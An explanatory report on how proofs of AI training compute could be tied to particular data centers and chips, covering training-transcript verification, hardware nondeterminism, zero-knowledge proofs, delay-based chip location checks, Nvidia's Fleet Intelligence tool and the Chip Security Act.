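# Linking proofs of training compute to specific data centers

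## Why a proof of compute needs to name a place

A proof of training compute is evidence that lets an outsider check that an AI developer carried out a stated training run and used a stated amount of computation. A facility-linked proof also shows which data center and chips did the work, and between which dates. Governments could use such proofs to check domestic companies, or each other under a treaty. Nobody has built a complete system of this kind, though some components are in commercial use and others exist only as designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 candidate mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

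### Training, inference and the chips that do both

Current AI models consist of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a model, the developer's computers run it on a batch of data, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, without changing its weights.

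Both consist of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points, such as 1.5 × 0.2. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. At the H100's peak speed, that would take one chip about 3,640 days, or ten chips about a year.

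The H100 is an AI accelerator, a processor that does many of these operations in parallel and exchanges results quickly with nearby accelerators. Large training runs need thousands of accelerators working together in a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. A data center is the facility that houses the equipment. Several clusters can share a building, and a single cluster can span more than one, so a proof that identifies a cluster does not necessarily identify a place.

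The same accelerators can run both training and inference. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) gives the example of one set of chips that could host a single large training run, several small ones, or a finished model answering customers. Training and inference are hard to tell apart on an individual chip because both use the same basic arithmetic, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). These chips can also run climate models. Shavit compares the situation to uranium enrichment, where the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs if they run longer and in a different configuration.

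An inspector who counts the chips in a data center, and even sees them all running, still does not know whether they are training a new model. The operator can plausibly say they are running inference for an existing one. Sastry and colleagues note that inference for all of a model's users generally uses many times as much compute as training the model did.

### Why regulators count compute

Data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") are the three technical inputs to an AI model. Anyone with the data or the algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, but compute is physical. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make it well suited to government oversight. Large clusters are detectable, since they need thousands of chips, a big building and a lot of electricity. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally,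 few firms make the chips, and TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out another practical advantage, which is that a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts and others can verify the amount afterwards.

Training compute also roughly tracks what a model can do, which is why the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10²⁵ FLOP. That link has been weakening, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) attributes to newer methods, such as letting a model compute for longer while it answers or training it on the output of other models. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, is more skeptical and expects that neither a total FLOP count nor a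 split between training and inference would be enough to stop a state from developing AI covertly. Cankaya instead proposes capturing evidence of every piece of work, along with the hardware it ran on and when it ran. This would make the FLOP total less important and the link to particular chips more important.

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed the EU, US and UK rules and found that all three relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them.

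Erben and colleagues, who studied enforcement for the EU's Joint Research Centre, say self-reporting can fail if a provider reports too low a number or leaves out a training run altogether. A regulator can check for a low number by asking for two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the size of the model, and comparing them. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. Both estimates also come from the provider, so the comparison wouldn't catch false figures that are consistent with each other. They conclude that the regulator, or a third party it trusts, would need access to the hardware to detect fraud. Whoever inspects the hardware has to know which building to visit, and about 75% of data centers are outside Europe.

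### Provers, verifiers and commitments

In standard computer security terms, the prover operates the chips and must show what they did, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. In a domestic scheme, the prover might be an AI company and the verifier its regulator. Under a treaty, both might be governments.

Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", which breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. An example is a company that would hide a training run from a regulator who never visits, but would declare the same run to one who would probably find out. According to Cankaya, deterring such a prover requires that the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceed the expected gain. If a hidden run is worth $1 billion to the company and exposure would cost it $10 billion, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it.

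This assumption greatly reduces the work of verification, because the verifier can check a random sample of the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that *k* random checks catch at least one false record as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the share of the prover's records that are false. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks catch at least one false record about 96% of the time, regardless of how many records there are.

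The weakness is that a prover can deny cheating, since a mismatch might also come from a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software. A prover who expects to get away with blaming a malfunction has less to fear. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand for its typical false alarms and agreeing on a procedure for investigating the rest, though nobody has yet worked out that procedure.

Sampling also fails if the prover can rewrite a record after learning that the verifier wants to see it. A commitment prevents this. The prover runs the record through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string, and gives the verifier only the string. For example, a developer sends a regulator the hash of its training log in March, without showing the log itself. If the regulator asks for the log in June and the developer has changed a single digit, the log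 will no longer match the hash.

Two designs that exist only on paper would hash data at different places. In Shavit's, the chip's built-in software would, at random moments, hash whatever part of the model's weights was in its memory, and the prover would later have to produce a training record that accounts for the snapshot. Cankaya and colleagues would instead install devices on the cables at the edge of the site, to hash and timestamp all data entering and leaving a cluster of around 100,000 accelerators.

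A hash depends only on the content of a record, so the same training log gives the same hash whether the work ran in Texas or Norway. In both designs, the hardware that computes the hash provides the link to a place. Shavit's design uses a chip with a serial number, and the other uses a device on one site's cables.

### One run, two sites

Suppose a company owns a northern and a southern data center, each with 50,000 chips of the H100's speed. Sixty days are about 5.2 million seconds, so the most that either site could do in that time is

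50,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Real jobs run well below peak speed. At an assumed utilization of 40% (the share of peak speed that a job turns into useful operations), one site completes about 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days. The northern site spends that time on a single run of this size, and the company holds a truthful proof that the run took place at that size.

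Suppose a company has 50,000 chips at a northern site and 50,000 at a southern site, and it can prove that it carried out a training run large enough to keep 50,000 chips busy for 60 days. If the proof doesn't name a site, the company can show it to one inspector to account for the northern chips and to another to account for the southern chips over the same 60 days. The proof is accurate both times, but it hides the fact that the southern chips spent those 3 million chip-days on something else, which could be a second, undeclared training run as large as the first.

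Naming the chips and the dates closes this gap because a chip-day, unlike a file, cannot be in two places at once. Sastry and colleagues, contrasting compute with data, note that a chip has finite throughput and that no other job can use the capacity one job is occupying. The proof now accounts for 3 million particular chip-days in the north and cannot account for any in the south. If the run had spanned both sites, the proof would have to divide the 10²⁶ FLOP between them, and each share would account for only the chips that performed it.

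*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) addresses a related kind of double counting. It describes a security processor, attached to each accelerator, that would issue a "receipt" with every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting weights would give the model's total, and tracking would keep any operation from being counted twice toward the same model. In the two-site case, the same operation is counted toward both buildings, so the model's total can be correct while what the southern site computed remains unexplained.

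A proof of compute may not need to name a place if a single regulator oversees the company and has a full list of its sites. That regulator could notice the same proof filed for two sites. It could also add up the capacity of all the company's sites and see that 10²⁶ FLOP of proven work covers only half of what the two sites could have done. These checks stop working when the sites' inspectors answer to different governments, or when the company rents its second site abroad. Comparing hashes also catches only exact copies, and a shortfall in the company's total doesn't show which building to inspect.

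The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that disclosing basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider the location of data centers less sensitive than the models and code inside them. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This is a strong precedent for treaties between governments, but it is less relevant to a company that wants to keep its expansion plans from competitors.

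Developers and data center owners also have their own reasons to want the link. A developer may need to show which chips trained its model and for how long, while a cloud company may need to show which models its customers trained on its chips, to rule out an unreported run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both as unsolved problems. A proof linked to a specific facility would meet both needs with one record.

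### Four separate questions

A proof that names the northern site can still mislead in other ways. Separating four questions helps, since each needs different evidence.

- Did the work happen? A record could describe a run that never took place, or one of a different size.
- Where did it happen? Without an answer, the southern site can borrow the northern site's proof.
- Was it training? *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer who claims that 80% of a data center does inference and 20% does training, when the whole facility is working on one large run. At the northern site, that claim would shrink a run of 10²⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁵ on paper.
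- What else did the facility do? A sound proof covering 30 of the 60 days leaves the other 30 open, and closing that gap takes compute accounting, a comparison of all verified work with what the chips could have done.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem similarly. They separate checks on a prover's declared uses of compute from checks for undeclared uses, which could be in data centers the verifier knows about or in hidden ones. A proof about a known site cannot rule out a hidden one, so verifiers need other methods for that, such as tracking chip sales or intelligence work.

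They also warn that effort should go to the weakest check, because a prover who wants to hide a run needs to defeat only one check and will pick that one. The chance of catching the run is therefore roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. The real chance may be even lower, because small evasions at several checks may add up to a large one. If the company slightly understates its northern run and leaves a few weeks in the south unexplained, each gap may look like measurement error, even though the two together hold enough compute for a run it should have declared.

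## What a proof of training compute shows

Researchers have studied the first of the four questions, whether the work happened, for longer than the other three. They have taken two approaches. In one, the verifier repeats a sample of the training steps and compares the results with the prover's records. In the other, the prover supplies a mathematical proof that the steps are correct, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat any of them. The first approach has worked in tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters (weights). The second is still too slow to use for training a large model.

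Both need a training transcript, a stored record of the run that contains the data, the settings and the weights saved at regular intervals. A verifier can calculate the run's compute from the transcript. If each step takes 10²⁰ FLOP and the transcript covers a million steps, the run took 10²⁶ FLOP, as at the northern data center in the earlier example. But this figure is reliable only if the transcript is accurate, so the verifier needs a way to detect a false one.

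### Repeating a sample of the steps

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the basic method. Their proof has four parts:

- the model's weights, saved every *k* steps
- a list of the training examples that went into each step
- hashes of those examples
- the settings, such as the model's structure and its learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

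In its simplest form, a training step is

W₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Wₜ − η∇L(Wₜ),

where Wₜ is the set of weights after step *t*, η is the learning rate, and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the error on the current batch of data grows fastest. Anyone who has the weights, the batch and the settings can redo the step. The verifier loads a saved Wₜ, repeats the next *k* steps to get its own version W′₍ₜ₊ₖ₎, and accepts the prover's version if

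d(W′₍ₜ₊ₖ₎, W₍ₜ₊ₖ₎) ≤ δ,

where *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance agreed in advance. To save effort, the verifier checks only the largest changes in each epoch (one pass through the training data), because Jia and colleagues expected forgeries to show up there.

One test model was ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. Suppose the prover saved the weights every ten steps, and the largest change in one epoch came between steps 39,000 and 39,010. The verifier checks that the ten batches match their hashes, loads the weights from step 39,000, runs ten steps, and measures the distance from the result to the saved weights for step 39,010. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. A distance of 0.01 would pass, and 0.6 would fail. With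 one such check per epoch, the verifier repeats 2,000 steps, or about 2.6% of the run.

The verifier has to restart from saved weights each time, rather than repeat the whole run and compare the final weights, because small numerical differences build up over a long run. When Jia and colleagues repeated a whole run with the same starting weights and the same order of data, the two ResNet-20 models ended up 0.955 apart on that scale, almost as far as two unrelated models. The error was 0.001 when they repeated one step at a time.

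The method is secure only if forging a proof takes at least as much compute as honest training. Jia and colleagues argued that it does, but *SEDULity* (2025), a proposal for using training as the work behind a blockchain, reports that later researchers produced forgeries that passed the check with significantly less compute than training takes. Researchers have also concluded that making the check robust will require a better theoretical understanding of deep learning.

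Forgery that takes little compute would be a serious problem for checks on a facility. Suppose producing a false transcript takes 1% as much compute as the run it describes. The company with two sites could then account for the southern site's 3 million chip-days with a run that never happened, and use nearly all of that chip time for something else.

### Fixing the data in advance

Jia and colleagues were mainly concerned with ownership disputes and outsourced training, where someone might claim training they didn't do. A regulator also has to worry about a developer who does more training than it declares. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addressed both problems with proof-of-training-data. Under its definition, the verifier must, with high probability, accept an honest transcript and reject any transcript that names the wrong dataset.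 This must hold against any forger with realistic computing power, even one who uses more compute than the original run. Choi and colleagues did not claim to have met this standard, and described their checks as heuristics.

Their first addition removes the prover's freedom to choose convenient starting weights or a convenient order of data. Both normally come from a random seed, a number that starts a random number generator. Here the prover has to compute the seed from the data:

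s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and *r* is a random number that the prover picks. If the prover changes one letter in one example, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the order of all the data. A prover who wants to swap in a different dataset afterwards would have to find one that happens to produce the same run.

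The second addition tests whether the model was really trained on the declared data. For a while after training on an example, a model does slightly better on it. Choi and colleagues measured this as the average error on held-out examples minus the error on the declared example. If held-out texts have an average error of 3.2 and a declared text has an error of 3.0, the score is 0.2. The score should jump between the last weights saved before training on the text and the first saved after. The test only requires running the model, which takes less compute than training it, and the verifier can test 1% of the examples. Choi and colleagues estimate that the new checks use 1.3% as much compute as the original run.

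They tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, and on published models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 runs, the test could distinguish honest stretches of training from ones that had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. It could not detect extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Repeating the affected stretch revealed extra data even when it made up only 5% of that stretch, but the verifier first has to pick the right stretch.

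Choi and colleagues listed other limits. Small additions can escape notice, and the verifier needs access to the developer's data, weights and code, and hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. The seed doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data doesn't exist when training starts. This gap is larger than it was in 2023 because reinforcement learning has become a major part of building the most capable models.

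*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested both earlier methods against a cheater who knew the checks, and each method accepted a false run in at least one setting. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) confirmed that the memorization test often misses undeclared data.

Liu and Sharma instead record every step of training. Their software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, hashes the batch, signs the record and links it to the previous record. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates. In their tests, this caught added, removed and substituted data almost every time once the amount was large enough to affect the model's behavior. They built it to make academic results easier to trust, and the fast version assumes that a developer can't tamper with scrambled software on its own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a university lab, but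 a government checking a rival would probably want a stronger guarantee.

### Why repeated steps differ

Repeating a step usually doesn't give exactly the same numbers, which complicates all of these checks. The results differ because computers round after every operation, so the order of operations matters. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004, rounds to 1.00, adds 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

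A chip that does thousands of additions in parallel may do them in a different order each time. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) give two reasons besides rounding why results can vary. Different chip types divide the same calculation into different pieces, and delays in fetching data from memory change which piece finishes first. They could get identical results from repeated runs on one type of chip, but three Nvidia chip types produced three different models from the same data and seed.

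A verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a cheater can escape detection by staying within that margin. Researchers have tried several ways to narrow it.

The most direct is to force the chips to add in a fixed order, which is called deterministic training. Estimates of the cost vary widely:

- *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of speed in matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models.
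- *DASH* (2026) found that the deterministic mode of one widely used component could lower throughput by up to 37.9%, and recovered part of the loss with better scheduling.
- *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit in full, puts the cost at about five times that of ordinary optimized software.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes deterministic training "with minimal performance overhead".

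The DeepSeek result is the most encouraging because it comes from a leading developer that wanted determinism for its own reasons, such as finding bugs. *DASH* also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. If so, some developers may already have much of what a strict check would need. It's less clear that a verifier with different chips could reproduce their results exactly. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) achieved identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for one type of layer during inference.

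Srivastava and colleagues let the prover and auditor use different types of chip and corrected for the differences in their results. Both sides calculate with extra digits and then round, which usually removes the mismatch. Rounding fails when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 rounds to 2, while 2.5001 rounds to 3. In borderline cases the prover records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice. This gave exact matches across the three chip types for GPT-2 and a larger image classifier, ResNet-50, so no tolerance was needed and the two sides could compare hashes. If the final hashes differ, the two sides search for the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the run, which takes about 17 comparisons for 78,000 steps.

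The method is "optimistic" in that the client accepts the result unless it has reason to call in an auditor. If it does call one in, the auditor has to repeat the entire run, which would take another 3 million chip-days for the northern site.

Su and colleagues kept a tolerance but set it by measuring how much the gradients differed when they ran the same honest training on ten chip types, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. Under fixed settings, fewer than 0.5% of honest steps failed. No cheating run passed in their tests, but the method is designed to cover only cheating that visibly changes the gradients. The verifier can repeat stretches of up to 2,000 steps, so few copies of the weights need to be saved. This matters for large models because one copy of the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes.

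Another option is to recompute smaller pieces of the run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. The prover saves and hashes only the values that enter and leave each block. The verifier then recomputes a random selection of blocks inside a sealed-off part of a processor, which keeps the model's weights secret. Rounding errors build up less in smaller blocks, so the verifier can use a tighter tolerance, but smaller blocks require more hashing and storage. If a prover has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random has about a 65% chance of catching it.

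| Method | Largest language model tested | Added cost | What the verifier repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 20–40% more training time | The whole run, if challenged |
| Liu and Sharma | GPT-style model, 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time | A random 1% of updates |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 4 billion | 14.3% more computation | Random stretches of the run |
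| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, 14 billion | 11–28% more training time | Random blocks of layers and steps |

None of these tests came close to the scale a regulator would care about. Liu and Sharma's main performance tests used two chips, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384. The two methods tested on the largest models, from Jin and colleagues and from Su and colleagues, checked the further training of an existing model, which takes far less compute than training one from scratch.

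### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. For training, this would let a developer keep its data and weights secret, and the verifier would not need a large cluster or have to allow for rounding errors.

The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training is harder to prove than inference because the proof also has to cover the gradients, the random selection of data, and the running totals that the training software keeps for each weight. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one step, on 16 images, for a model with 10 million parameters. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. Even at 22 minutes per step, proving that run would take 275 days, and GPT-2 is tiny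 by current standards.

Some recent proofs are much faster, but they cover less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step, which a prover can fold into one certificate for the whole run, from proofs that the finished model has some property. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) belongs to the second group. It shows that the model reaches a stated score on texts the auditor picked after the developer committed to the weights. This takes 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The proof does not cover gradient calculations or weight updates, so it provides no evidence of how much computation the training took.

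In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that a proof of the training itself could become practical. An earlier estimate, which they take from Baker and colleagues, put the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training. They estimate that their design would add only 2–10% to the developer's costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, or until mid-2029 if counted from June 2026.

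Most of the saving comes from sampling. The chips train as usual and hash their intermediate results. Later, the auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results, and the developer proves only that those entries are correct. If at least 1% of the entries in a table of results are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. The proofs would also carry a running total of FLOP, and a step that took the total over a declared limit would have no valid proof. Of these designs, this one comes closest to what a compute threshold requires.

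But nobody has built the design, and its cost figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems, and the 36-month timeline depends on coordinated progress on them. They consider the riskiest to be producing a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has done. This seems to conflict with the 10-million-parameter proof that Srivastava and colleagues cite. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues may mean a proof of the exact rounded arithmetic that chips perform, since existing systems prove a simplified version of it. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, models that use only some of their parameters for each word, or runs that span several data centers. Many of the largest current models involve at least one of these.

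### What follows from a valid proof

Suppose these problems are solved, and the company with two data centers gives the regulator a flawless proof of its 10²⁶ FLOP run. The regulator then has good evidence that someone produced these weights by carrying out the declared steps on the declared data.

A proof of training compute doesn't necessarily cover all the compute used to make a model, because the run may have started from an existing model. If a company first used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and then 10²⁴ FLOP to improve it, a proof of the second run covers about 1% of the total. Jia and colleagues would also require a proof for the starting weights, and for any weights those came from, back to a random start. They also tested whether starting weights look random. For ResNet-20, the test could detect training after an average of about seven steps.

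The proof also doesn't rule out other runs. Each transcript describes one run, so a company with two transcripts can hand over one and withhold the other. Choi and colleagues include the prover's own random number in the seed so that developers can train several times on the same data. Their scheme makes it hard to find a second dataset that explains the same weights, but it doesn't limit how many other models the company trains.

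The chips may also have done more work than is counted in the proof. For example, they repeat steps after a crash, and the checks themselves require hashing and calculating with extra digits. If these redundant operations came to a quarter of the counted ones, the chips would have performed 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a proven 10²⁶. Slow software also increases the chip time a run needs. *OPEN-1B* reached a utilization of only 3.3% on a single server, and at that rate a run would occupy its chips about 12 times as long as at the 40% assumed for the northern site. A regulator who has only the proven figure can't tell whether the remaining chip time was wasted or used for another job, which matters when accounting for the whole facility.

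Finally, the proof doesn't show where the work happened, because the verifier's check, like a hash, is designed to give the same answer whichever machine did the work. Rounding differences might have hinted at the type of chip, but methods that make training more reproducible remove them. Publishing a hash of the transcript shows that it existed by a certain date, but not when the chips did the work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that produces all the hashes itself could invent a consistent set for a computation that never ran. Their design therefore adds an outside check, a device on the cluster's network cables.

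## Verifying which chips a data center holds

A proof can account for a facility's chips only if the verifier knows which chips the facility has. The verifier needs a list of those chips, a way to check it, and an agreed meaning of "facility". Most work on chip location comes from export control, where the main question is which country a chip is in, so it rarely needs a definition of "facility".

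"Facility" could mean a campus, a building or a cluster. Say the northern site has two buildings 800 meters apart, with 25,000 chips in each and a fast network joining them. If the facility is the whole campus, the operator can move chips between the buildings without changing the list, but an inspector has to search both buildings to confirm it. If the facility is one building, the inspector has less to search, but a training run that uses both buildings has to appear on two lists. A cluster most closely matches how a training run uses chips. However, an operator can change a cluster's boundary through its network settings, without moving any chips, and could extend it to chips at the southern site.

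The building is probably the best unit for the list because its boundaries are fixed. The list can still record which network each chip is connected to, so that a proof of one large run can include both buildings. Listing chips by building does make the verifier's job harder, because telling these two buildings apart takes a method accurate to a few hundred meters, whereas accuracy to within a hundred kilometers or so is enough for two distant campuses.

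### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is the obvious way to locate something, but its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading alternative is delay-based location verification, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* examined in 2024. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank.) It works like this:

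1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number rules out a recording of an earlier reply.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

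If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the signal's speed, the distance *d* to the chip is at most

d ≤ v × t / 2.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A chip whose reply arrives within 1 millisecond is therefore at most 100 km away, and one whose reply arrives within 10 microseconds is at most 1 km away. A server 300 km from the northern site can't get a reply through fiber in less than 3 milliseconds, so it can at best show that the chip is within 300 km. Combining measurements from several servers can narrow down the location, since the chip must be within the maximum distance from each server.

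Only an on-site server can narrow a chip's location to a particular building, and even then it is difficult. A 1 km circle around a server in one northern building would also include the other building. The chip's reply would have to arrive within 1 microsecond to shrink the circle to 100 meters. Signing the reply also takes time, and every 10 microseconds of signing adds a kilometer to the circle unless the verifier knows exactly how much time to subtract.

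A quick reply shows that the chip is near, because an operator can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy. The 100 km figure assumes ordinary fiber. A bound that holds for any kind of link has to use the full speed of light, which gives 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn that unusually fast links could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, and that anyone who took control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements. They recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and keeping a central register of where each chip is supposed to be.

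Measurements show that accuracy depends heavily on the distance to the nearest landmark server. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested rented GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator Nvidia sells). Their landmarks were mostly devices in RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring the internet. Using 168 landmarks, they located an Nvidia B200 to within 44 km of its claimed data center. The nearest landmark got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a circle with a radius of 79 km. For an older V100, the nearest landmark gave a radius of 298 km, and they could place the chip only to within 270 km. Both tests ruled out all 11 false locations tried. An earlier test, of a machine in Sofia, used 30 vantage points. Its smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and it could not rule out Reykjavik.

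Other accuracy figures are in the same range. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives about 20 miles (32 km) at best, a figure it attributes to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) via a Tech Times article. By the formula above, 32 km corresponds to a round trip of 0.32 milliseconds. Either accuracy is enough to distinguish the northern site from a southern one several hundred kilometers away, but not two data centers in the same city.

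### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind in use. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (Reuters, carried by The Star, December 2025) describes it as optional software that could indicate which country a chip is in. The software measures communication delays to Nvidia's servers, and an Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services, according to the same report in Free Malaysia Today (2025).

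On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that the tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. It also said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. They could then verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The announcement gave no start date for the requirement, as Voltgrid News pointed out.

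This system is deployed on about as many chips as the two sites in the running example hold. But it was built to catch smuggling, so it doesn't need to tell one building from another. It also depends on Nvidia's servers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers instead, to avoid conflicts of interest. An independent operator would matter even more under a treaty, since a foreign government would have little reason to accept measurements from an American chip company.

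The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported chips. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in the House of Representatives on May 15, 2025 (Reuters, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It was not yet law in mid-November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described it as one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December.

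The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. Options include timed replies and on-site audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill's "periodic" audits, unlike random ones, would give an operator time to prepare. The bill states that it does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

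Opponents doubt that tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale because chips sit inside servers, often in opaque chains of ownership and hosting. Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 chips, which weakens the argument about scale but doesn't show that the tool would withstand an operator trying to deceive it.

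Even if it passed in full, the bill would do little to help link proofs of training compute to specific data centers. It covers only chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would not apply to a developer's data center in Texas.

### Recognizing an individual chip

A timed reply shows where the secret key is, so it locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. According to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), Nvidia did not design its key storage to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. An operator with the right laboratory equipment might be able to extract the key and let another device answer in the chip's place. The chip would then be listed at one data center while it was working at another. Each chip has its own key, so the operator would have to repeat the attack for every chip it wanted to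 hide, but researchers have not established what that would cost.

Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip instead by the slight physical differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. In their test, the processing units on a GPU race to add 1 to a shared counter, and software records the order in which they do so. That order differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints before selling the chip, and a landmark server would later request that the chip reproduce one. Each request includes a new seed that changes which parts of the chip race and when, so an operator can't store one answer and reuse it.

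The test covered 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with ten runs per chip for each of two seeds, or 480 runs in total. Eight of every ten runs served as the record and the other two as the later check. A single check identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Running the check twice and keeping the better match identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

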